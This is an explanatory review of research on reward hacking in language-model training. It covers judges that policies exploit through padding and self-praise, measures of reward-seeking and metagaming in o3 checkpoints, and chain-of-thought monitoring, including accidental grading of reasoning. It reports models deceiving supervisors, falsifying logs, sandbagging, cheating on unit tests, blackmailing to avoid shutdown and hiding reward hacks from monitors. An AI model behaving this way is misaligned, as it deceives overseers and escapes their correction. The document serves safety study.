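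The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well the trained models performed. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of rough answers that the checker accepted, keeping only those on one side of the true value. The checker made fewer mistakes at first, but the trained models did worse, probably because the reward now pushed them to guess consistently too high or too low.

Using an accurate checker for one step in ten largely rescued the runs that had got stuck, but the collapsing run needed it for every second step. In most cases, the policy still triggered the judge's error but combined it with correct working.

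### Auditing a judge before training

The arithmetic experiments showed the harm only after training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict it from the judge alone. They needed a task where a program can compute the true quality of an explanation, not just the correctness of an answer, so they used security rules that allow or block actions by AI agents. The rules depend on ten features, such as the tool, the target and the agent's past violations. Because there are only 124,416 possible situations, a program can check them all and list the smallest sets of features that determine each decision.

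The policy explains a decision by citing features. Its true reward is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cited features that matter) and recall (the share it cites of a set of features sufficient to settle the decision).

| Explanation | Precision | Recall | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites two of the three | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Cites all three and five irrelevant ones | 0.375 | 1 | 0.55 |

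The shorter explanation is better, but a judge that checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision would give the padded one the maximum score.

Selection error is the probability that, given two explanations with different true rewards, a judge scores the worse one higher. Ties count as half, so a judge that can't tell explanations apart has a selection error of 0.5. The audit also records whether the judge's scores are too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic). The audit uses prepared explanations and requires no training.

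Arunkumar and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model against each flawed judge for 150 steps. The model's true reward on rules it had not trained on started at 0.731. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs.

| What the judge does | Selection error | Final true reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computes the exact reward | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | Improvement |
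| Checks only that the cited features are enough | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 | Padding |
| Measures only recall | 0.132 | 0.692 | Padding |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 0.504 | 0.714 | Learning stops |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 | Little harm |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 | Diluted learning |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 | Diluted learning |
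| Lacks one of the security rules | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 | No clear harm |
| Confuses similar features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 | Little or no harm |
| Uses a language model to find the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 | No clear harm |

The results fall into four patterns:

- **Padding.** The judge that checked only for enough features reported 0.940 at the end of one run, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward reached 0.871 on average. The policy had learned to cite more features, about eight per explanation by the end.
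- **Starvation.** Almost every answer got the allow-or-block decision right, so the judge that checked only the decision gave them all the same reward. The policy received no learning signal in 137 of 150 steps.
- **Dilution.** Random misreadings wasted part of each update. A 15% error rate per feature sounds mild, but with ten features it alters 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, of the explanations. It is therefore much harsher than 15% noise in Plesner and colleagues' experiments.
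- **Harmless errors.** The judge that lacked a rule gave scores that were far too low, but it mostly ranked explanations correctly, and GRPO depends mainly on the ranking.

The paper's title emphasises optimism because, for the same selection error and the same share of steps with a learning signal, optimistic judges did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. This is plausible, since the policy can learn to produce whatever an optimistic judge wrongly rewards, while a pessimistic judge only withholds rewards it should have given. The claim is limited to that matched comparison. The 15% misreadings, which made the judge pessimistic, still did about as much damage as the judge that was open to padding.

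The policy trained with the language-model judge did as well as with the exact reward. The team had informally expected it to exploit the judge, whose scores early in training averaged 0.884 when the true reward was 0.731. The audit instead found that the judge scored slightly too low and made few ranking errors. But this was a single run, and the judge only had to identify which features an explanation cited, while a program did the rest of the scoring. Judging the quality of a medical answer leaves far more room for error.

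The size of the damage did not replicate. In the original runs, training with the judge that was open to padding lowered the policy's true reward by 0.218 compared with exact training. When Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote the training code in different software and ran ten more comparisons, the reduction was between 0.017 and 0.096, and it was more than two standard errors from zero in seven of the ten. Differences in adapter size, numerical precision and training length did not explain the discrepancy. For one model, the reduction did grow from 0.017 to 0.087 when the policy began training with a better grasp of the task. An audit like this can therefore identify a risky judge, but it can't yet predict how much the judge will lower true reward.

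The padding was also easy to miss on a new task. On real security policies from public software projects, a model trained to pad had the highest overall score of all the models tested, 0.779. Citing nearly everything happened to barely lower the score on those policies, so only the model's low precision revealed the padding.

### Which flaw will the policy find first?

A judge may have many flaws, but a flaw affects training only if the policy produces an answer that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined the two in a quantity called exposure:

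$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

Exposure is the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers per training step. N is the number of answers sampled per step, p is the share of the policy's answers that show a given pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate, or how often it wrongly accepts that pattern.

This example uses a training run with 256 samples per step and two answer patterns. In the first, the answer claims authority instead of solving the problem. In the second, it asserts that it is correct and refers vaguely to a proof. The acceptance rates below come from one of Lyu and colleagues' judges, and the policy's rates are illustrative.

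| Pattern | Share of the policy's answers | Judge accepts | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims authority | 2% | 61% | 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 = 3.1 |
| Gestures at a proof | 0.5% | 90% | 256 × 0.005 × 0.90 = 1.2 |

The policy would earn nearly three times as many rewards by claiming authority as by suggesting a proof without giving one, so training would probably reinforce claims of authority first. A test of the judge alone would make the suggested proof look like the most serious problem.

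To test the idea, Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with one of seven judges as the only source of reward. They tracked 14 known patterns, including stray symbols, random characters and instructions addressed to the grader. The model produced these by itself only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so the team planted them through a short round of fine-tuning. Each pattern appeared in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the team varied which patterns were common.

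The policy came to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in 6 of those runs and was the policy's most frequent pattern in 2. The team then ran six more tests with only two patterns planted, chosen so that one had higher exposure and the other ranked higher on one of the other measures. In all six, the policy first exploited the pattern with higher exposure.

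A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not prevent the policy from exploiting its errors. Two related judges graded ordinary answers correctly about 98% and 93% of the time. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one, because the more accurate judge accepted some of the planted patterns more often.

Exposure predicts only the start of exploitation. In several runs, a second pattern later overtook the first. Even after most answers show one pattern, another can spread if the judge accepts it more often. Fixing one flaw may also achieve little. In two runs, the researchers blocked the pattern that had originally been exploited first, and another took its place with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

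### Why hard questions make exploitation easier

All the exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' main runs happened on hard problems, which the model originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. None happened on problems that it solved five to seven times. This follows from how GRPO sets advantages. In a group of eight, if the judge accepts a share q of the answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of

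$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

In a group of eight answers, GRPO gives an accepted answer an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only one accepted, but 0.72 if the judge accepts five. A rare wrong answer that the judge wrongly accepts therefore gets the same extra weight as a rare correct one.

The judge must also accept a pattern more often than the policy's usual answers, or training will make the pattern less common. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones. A claim of authority that the judge accepts 61% of the time therefore does far better than average on a hard problem, but about average on an easy one. However, the hard and easy sets came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

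These results come from one small policy with planted patterns. In the main runs, planted examples made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, far more than a developer would expect by accident. The two-pattern runs used 3% to 3.8%, which is closer to what accidental contamination might produce. In the control runs with nothing planted, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. Larger models might develop exploits that nobody has listed, and nobody can calculate the exposure of an unknown pattern.

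### Self-praise in a real training run

Exploitation also occurs without planted examples. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a case from training a model to simulate computer environments. The model predicts what an environment would return after an agent's action, such as a terminal command or a tap on a phone screen. A language model scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including format and factual accuracy.

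The policy learned to insert praise into its predictions. For example, a simulated tool response would include a remark that the operation had succeeded and everything was filled in correctly. The policy also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. Both behaviors raised the score without making the simulation more realistic.

The team's main remedy was to add a rule-based check. Some training examples came with code that could check the prediction, and the team weighted its pass-or-fail result one to nine against the judge's score. Praise can't change that result, so it gives training a fixed reference point even at a low weight. Egashira and colleagues similarly used an accurate checker from time to time, which rescued runs that were stuck but not the one that was collapsing.

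The Qwen Team also made the judge sort the content by type and require an exact match wherever only one output was possible, so praise there did not raise the score. In another change, the software passed only the final prediction to the judge, which kept any praise in the policy's reasoning from affecting the score.

### Detecting exploitation from training logs

In a real run, it is hard to tell when this kind of behaviour begins, because nobody knows the true quality of every answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL to get round this. (They are a different team from the one behind *LLaVA-Critic-R1*.) One judge scores the answer against a rubric, and a second adds a bonus if the answer has a particular feature:

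$$R = R_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

Here b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, a certain format, blessings and self-praise. Because the environment records the clean score and the bonus separately, researchers can see when the policy starts to pursue the bonus instead of quality. The clean score still comes from an ordinary language-model judge, so it is only a reference and not the true quality.

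Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on instruction following and on health questions, adding a reward bonus for one feature in each run. The model exploited the bonus in six of eight runs. On HealthBench, it scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

The policy learned to exploit some features much sooner than others. Blessings dominated its answers by step 68 in the health run, while self-praise took more than 450 steps to do so in both settings. The early features tended to occur in good answers anyway, so ordinary training made them more common (in Lyu and colleagues' terms, increased their exposure) before the policy began to exploit them. Because exploitation can take hundreds of steps to appear, a short trial run could easily miss a flaw like the one the Qwen Team found.

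The team then tested whether a language-model agent could use the training logs to find when the exploitation began. The agent saw the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared answers from early and late in training, proposed a feature that might be earning undeserved reward, and searched for the point where that feature became common. The table compares its best version with a simpler monitor that checked the policy's reasoning one step at a time.

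| Run | Exploitation begins | Agent's estimate | Step-by-step monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 | 482 | 332 |
| Certain words, instructions | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Certain format, instructions | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Certain words, health | 91 | 86 | Missed |
| Blessings, health | 68 | 75 | Missed |
| Self-praise, health | 460 | 454 | Missed |

The agent found all six, usually to within 16 steps. Its estimate for the format run was 82 steps late, but exploitation grew slowly in that run, and the starting point depends on the threshold used. The simpler monitor missed half the runs, even when it was also given the scores. A single answer with a kind closing phrase looks harmless, and only the change over time reveals the problem. The policy can also drift towards such phrases without reasoning about its grader.

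General-purpose coding agents also found all six cases, but were less accurate about when each began. Every run in the comparison had exactly one planted flaw, so the comparison didn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a healthy run or how it would handle several flaws at once.

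## What the policy has learned once the judge is gone

In Wang and colleagues' test environment, policies learned to praise themselves or offer blessings because a judge gave a bonus for it. A deployed policy gets no bonus, but it may keep the behaviour, depending on what training left in its weights. Three things can remain: the intended skill, habits that once earned reward, and a disposition to do whatever the policy believes a grader wants. ("Belief" here just means absorbed information that can affect what a model does.)

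Suppose a judge of medical answers gives credit for naming a drug's main side effect. The table compares three policies that all learned to name it.

| Situation | Intended skill | Habit | Grader-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training question about a drug | Names the side effect | Names it | Names it |
| User only asks how to spell the drug's name | Leaves it out | Names it | Depends on what it thinks graders reward |
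| Policy learns that graders now want short answers | Names it if the patient needs it | Names it | Leaves it out |
| Policy believes nobody is grading | Names it if the patient needs it | Names it | Hard to predict |

The three policies earn the same reward on the training questions, so the policy gradient can't favour one over another. A real policy may combine all three.

### Vestigial reasoning

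A policy may at first need to write "16 − 3 − 4 = 9" to solve the duck problem, and later be able to answer 18 directly. It still writes the steps before every correct answer, so GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same credit, keeps reinforcing them. Steps that remain after the policy no longer needs them are called vestigial reasoning. A length penalty would discourage them.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each token and compared the probability of the final answer at that point with its probability after the full reasoning. If the answer is already 90% likely before any reasoning and stays at 90% throughout, the reasoning scores 0 for causal importance.

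After a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on 40 kinds of puzzle, with a rule to check answers, the causal importance of its reasoning fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. It rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. A low score could also mean that the opening steps settled the answer and the rest was padding. But on the puzzles where the reasoning ended up both unimportant and too vague for another model to follow, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well or better, so it evidently didn't need the text there.

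A short stage of imitating good reasoning before reinforcement learning helped, as did an extra reward for reasoning that was causally important and clear. Training with the extra reward reached the same accuracy as ordinary training. However, once the importance and clarity scores are used as rewards, they are no longer gold-standard measures.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

If a policy has learned to please its grader, its behavior will depend on what it believes about the grader. We can test for this by changing those beliefs and checking whether the behavior changes, since a habit would persist regardless.

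Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues devised such a test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scorer in an evaluation or a monitor after deployment. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a model that answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and stray metadata in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones.

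To measure reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs about what a grader rewards. They fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents, such as articles, memos and training manuals, that presented claims about the grader as true. The documents never showed a model acting on those claims, so the model could not simply imitate the behaviour. Stating what the grader rewards in the prompt is a poor way to measure reward-seeking, because a capable model may recognise the test.

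Most of the claims concerned harmless points of Python style, such as whether to build a list with a one-line comprehension or a longer for-loop. If a model learns that graders prefer comprehensions and starts to write more of them, it may be trying to please the grader. It may also have inferred that users like them. Models did make this kind of inference in early trials.

To separate the two explanations, Højmark and colleagues set the grader against another authority. One copy of the model learned that graders want comprehensions and users want loops, and another copy learned the reverse. The grader gap is

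$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

R is the share of answers with feature f, which here is the use of comprehensions. G is the grader, D is the opposing authority, and the subscripts show what each one favors. The figures below are illustrative.

| Policy | Comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't | Comprehensions when users want them and the grader doesn't | Gap |
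|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 80% | 30% | +50 points |
| Follows users | 30% | 80% | −50 points |
| Writes comprehensions from habit | 80% | 80% | 0 |

To average across features, Højmark and colleagues convert each rate R to its log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), before subtracting. The +50 points then become 1.39 − (−0.85) = 2.23. Log-odds give more weight to changes near 0% or 100%. A rise from 50% to 59% counts as 0.36, but a rise from 90% to 99% counts as 2.40.

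### The gap during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities, and the checkpoints had no safety training.

The documents covered three style choices and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The law served as a control because it should have little influence on a coding model. Testing every pair of authorities in both directions took 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. Each model then worked through 14 sets of coding tasks.

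The average gap in the grader's favour rose over training against all three opponents. The estimated probability that it was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first was essentially 1 in each case. Pairs without the grader changed much less, so the rise was not just a growing tendency to obey authorities in general. These control pairs still changed somewhat, and the estimated probability of an increase was 0.98 for users against EU law.

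The rise was clear on short Python tasks but uneven elsewhere. On one set of tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and users probably shrank.

### Honesty that depends on the grader

The same method can test behaviour that matters more than coding style. In one test, a model needs a restricted tool to finish a coding task but has to promise a supervisor not to use it. Højmark and colleagues taught one copy of each checkpoint that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and taught another copy the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

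| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one hand-picked transcript, the late checkpoint noted that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, called its own plan "explicit deception" and broke the promise anyway.

Reading that graders reward finishing the task didn't make the late checkpoint less honest, since it already broke the promise about as often before it read any documents. Reading that graders reward honesty made it much more honest, even though those documents also said that leadership wanted the task finished. Its honesty after reading them would give little assurance about its behaviour under a different grader.

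The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could avoid a penalty by falsifying regulatory reports. The documents described situations much like these tests, so the results are weaker evidence about honesty in unrelated settings.

### Checking the measure on known models

Nobody knows o3's true disposition, so Højmark and colleagues also tested models whose dispositions were known. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, it rated the user-pleasing model as slightly favouring the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, which had to overcome the model's existing lean towards the grader.

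Better evidence comes from two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, independently trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the unit tests. The table shows the average gap for comprehensions on short Python tasks when the grader was set against each of the other authorities.

| Model | Before training to cheat | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
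| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood had separately judged that gpt-oss-120b absorbed the training more strongly, which fits the larger rise. The synthetic documents didn't mention editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than one trick. The gap could therefore be a useful warning sign during training, although nobody has yet shown that it can identify a faulty grader in a live run.

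### Reward-seeking, reward hacking and metagaming

The cheating models show that reward hacking and reward-seeking can occur together, but neither requires the other. Both also differ from metagaming. *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario's story. The term comes from tabletop games, where players metagame by using knowledge their characters don't have.

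| Term | What it refers to | Example without the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Behaviour that depends on beliefs about what a grader rewards | Keeping a promise only because graders reward honesty, without writing about graders |
| Reward hacking | Raising the reward without achieving the goal | Skipping difficult unit tests out of habit |
| Metagaming | Reasoning about oversight from outside the scenario | Noting that a task may be a test, then doing what the user asked anyway |

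Metagaming is easier to find because it appears in the model's written reasoning, but it is weak evidence about motives. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that it increased during the o3 run, on tests of both alignment and capability. In one test, the model reasoned about oversight more and more, while its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. The model also increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to oversight outside the scenario, so a keyword search designed early in the run would have missed much of the later metagaming.

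### What the gap can and can't show

The grader gap measures a causal effect, since the two copies differ only in their documents. It doesn't depend on the model reporting its reasons. But the two copies learn different things about what graders reward, and neither learns that grading has stopped. The gap therefore doesn't show what a reward-seeking model does without a grader, the case in the last row of the medical example. It also doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal.

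Several features of the o3 results call for caution:

- **Recall.** Later checkpoints brought up the documents' claims more often in their reasoning, which could account for part of the rise. The gap still grew when Højmark and colleagues kept only answers that recalled a preference correctly. However, that filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of ten task sets.
- **One-sided recall.** When the reasoning mentioned an authority's preference, it was nearly always the grader's. A model that doesn't recall what users want isn't knowingly siding against them. It might even assume that they agree with the grader, which is the ambiguity that the contrast was supposed to remove.
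- **Side effects.** Fine-tuning on millions of words may change more than the intended belief, and the team didn't broadly compare the models before and after.
- **Null results.** The documents needed a lot of adjustment before the method worked, so a gap of zero on a new model could mean either no reward-seeking or a poor set of documents.

The main alternative, stating the conflict in the prompt, did worse. It detected that the o3 checkpoints leaned towards the grader, but it could not rank the checkpoints consistently.

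### Do the results apply to released models?

The o3 checkpoints come from a single run and were never released. The released o3 had further training, including safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the released model with the late checkpoint on several alignment tests.

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint → released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint → released o3 |
|---|---|---|
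| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not reported |
| Deliberately underperforming to avoid restrictions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

The late checkpoint's 87% rate of broken promises is therefore a poor guide to how often the released model would lie. The falsified logs nearly disappeared, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether the released model learned to be honest, or learned that graders reward honesty and stopped writing about graders.

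Released models also provide some direct evidence. The 33-point gap for gpt-oss-120b was measured on the version OpenAI released, before Redwood's training, so a released model can lean towards the grader on coding style. Kimi K2.5's gap was 2 points, so the size of the lean varies between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, tested only with the conflict in the prompt, gave unstable results. With the conflict in the user's message, it favoured the grader over users by 40 points, but adding one line that resembled a test label made it favour users by 5 points.

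Visible metagaming is rare in everyday use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on verbalised metagaming, and cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

### Training on actions and training on reasons

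Developers often respond to a failed safety test by training on similar cases. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined whether such training fixes the underlying problem or only improves the test result. They worked mainly with older versions of Anthropic's Claude. The tests gave the model a goal and an unethical way to pursue it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

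The researchers first generated similar scenarios and used a judge to keep the transcripts in which the model refused to misbehave. A second set also included the model's ethical reasons for refusing. In a third set, a user faced a dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. The model then learned to imitate these transcripts, so the judge selected examples rather than supplying a reward.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions on the tests |
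|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in test-like scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| Refusals with ethical reasons, larger set | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two sets look equally good on the tests, but the model trained on advice did best in a separate automated audit. Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in that audit, apparently even with the larger set that included reasons. Giving reasons may therefore not be enough if all the examples resemble the test. The quality of the advice also mattered, since misaligned actions rose to 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

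Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. It was trained on scenarios like those in a blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in that test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. It is unclear from the audit whether Sonnet 4.5 had learned a narrow habit or learned what that kind of test rewards, since neither would carry over to those situations.

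Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about AIs behaving well. This lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Gains from training on the principles lasted through later reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

Rewarding a model for going against what it learned is a harder test. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught gpt-oss-20b a set of rules that included avoiding harm, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps of this second training, models that had learned the rules gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model, which had the same training without first being taught the rules. After 120 steps, the rates were about equal.

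The models that had learned the rules still reasoned about them, but mostly to argue that they didn't apply, for instance because a shiv is only a small weapon. They did this before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. Adding reasons to the rules made little difference, though the reasons were rather artificial. One version derived all the other rules from American interests. Some effects of the earlier training did last. In a separate experiment that rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the models with rules also learned to cheat, but they still cheated less than the original model on written tasks unlike those in training. Kutasov and colleagues likewise don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

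## Helpers that read the model's reasoning

Khursheed and colleagues read their models' reasoning and found arguments for getting around the rules the models had learned. Reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways developers notice misbehaviour, but many training-only helpers exist to change that reasoning. SCMA's scorer lowers the reward for unimportant text, Tango's verifier labels steps as right or wrong, and SCOPE-RL's judge penalises redundant steps. OpenAI, by contrast, aims to keep graders away from the chain of thought altogether.

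The disagreement is about grading reasoning that people also use for oversight. Grading a proof written for a reader, like those that DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier scores, isn't controversial, because the proof is an answer.

### The case for grading reasoning

Grading a model's reasoning can improve the model in ways that checking its final answer can't. Tango's step labels led to more accurate answers, and SCMA's chunk scores led to shorter ones.

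Grading reasoning might also make models safer. People can't easily check the results of some tasks, such as writing a long research plan, so the reasoning may be the best evidence of quality. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) mainly warns that readable reasoning could be lost, but also says that supervising it could make models reason more safely and help people oversee such tasks. The paper calls for more research on the trade-off.

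Chen and colleagues worked with models of up to 8 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, where there is little misbehaviour to watch for. The conflict becomes serious if a developer applies the same design to a model that can act on its own.

### The case for leaving it alone

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes using one language model to read another's reasoning, which caught models subverting tests in coding tasks, deceiving users and giving up on problems that were too hard. OpenAI thinks such monitoring may be one of the few tools for overseeing superhuman models. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) presents it as one layer of defence alongside safety training, behavioural testing and code review by AI agents.

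*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes a recent hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of AI agents acting without permission. OpenAI has said that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

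Researchers generally expect that enough reward pressure on a model's reasoning will make it less informative. Google DeepMind measured one case of this in a small run that wasn't part of any production model, described in its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon (quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng 2026). When training put pressure on the reasoning, the share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, that share stayed roughly the same. This suggests that grading the reasoning caused the change, although the evidence comes from only one experiment.

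### Accidental grading at OpenAI

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken its own rule. It had scanned past training runs with a system built to detect training on reasoning automatically, and found that some graders, language models whose scores feed into the reward, had received the reasoning of the models they were grading. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account, which Redwood saw in draft. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, training used the affected grader on 1.5% of trajectories (full records of individual attempts).

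OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have had substantial effects, for three reasons:

- **Grader scores.** Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards that the graders gave.
- **Monitorability.** OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. The team also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the score was unaffected. It did not rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking.
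- **Deliberate tests.** In experiments that graded reasoning on purpose, various amounts of reinforcement learning weren't enough to change the properties the team checked, such as how confident the reasoning was. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models.

The monitorability score measures how well a monitor can identify a property of the model's behaviour from what it reads. The metric, called g-mean², is the share of positive cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the positives and clears 90% of the negatives scores 0.72. OpenAI has released code for this metric.

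### How a rare change could escape these measures

Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI. The evidence removed about 80% of the concern that news of the error would otherwise have added. Redwood still worries that a change could matter a great deal even if it is too rare to affect an average.

Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marked down only those. They would be 1.5% × 0.1% of all trajectories, or 15 in a million. (Redwood's review gives a figure ten times larger, apparently by mistake.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without otherwise changing its reasoning, and the monitorability score would stay the same because it measures other things.

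OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought this scenario was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. Redwood also thinks it unlikely, and puts the chance that the error suppressed mentions of misaligned goals or similar warning signs at very roughly 3%. Even if it did, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful. But developers would lose evidence about the model's goals, which they need when deciding whether to trust it. Later models trained on its outputs could also inherit the problem.

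The comparison of grader scores isn't sensitive enough to rule this out. Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders that didn't see it agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. If those two disagree 3% of the time, which Redwood considers plausible, the comparison could miss a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning.

A 1% effect on 1.5% of trajectories is small as a share of training, but the training run was very large. Redwood guesses that it might have involved ten trillion tokens, which gives

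$$0.01 \times 0.015 \times 10^{13} = 1.5 \times 10^{9}$$

or 1.5 billion affected tokens. That may be more than in almost any published research on how quickly such pressure damages monitorability. OpenAI knows the true scale but treats it as commercially sensitive. The calculation also assumes that a weak effect on many trajectories does as much as a strong effect on proportionally fewer, which nobody has established.

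OpenAI's deliberate tests partly address this objection, since they involved more affected samples than the released models did. But they tested common properties of reasoning, and a rare kind of remark might disappear before or after those properties change. Redwood suggested repeating the experiments with rare remarks as the target, which seems the most useful next step because it would test the scenario directly.

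### Repeated exposure at Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed a larger exposure in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. Because of a technical error, the code that computes rewards had access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. In some cases, preference models received it too. The affected episodes covered graphical interface use, office tasks and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Redwood's review of the OpenAI case gives the 8% figure for all three models.

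Anthropic said it didn't know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. In one partly reassuring test, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model solved the problems just as well, so it wasn't relying on the exact wording to carry hidden information. However, a paraphrase test can't show whether the model has stopped mentioning something.

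Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes this error as one of several. A separate fault had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed to graders, apparently because Anthropic had no clear policy on avoiding this. Redwood speculates that a few hours' work could have caught the larger error, for instance by inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code. A sample of that size would almost certainly include reasoning if 8% of inputs contained it, but the chance falls to about 1% if only 0.01% did. Redwood also suggests an automated check that alters only the reasoning and tests whether the reward changes.

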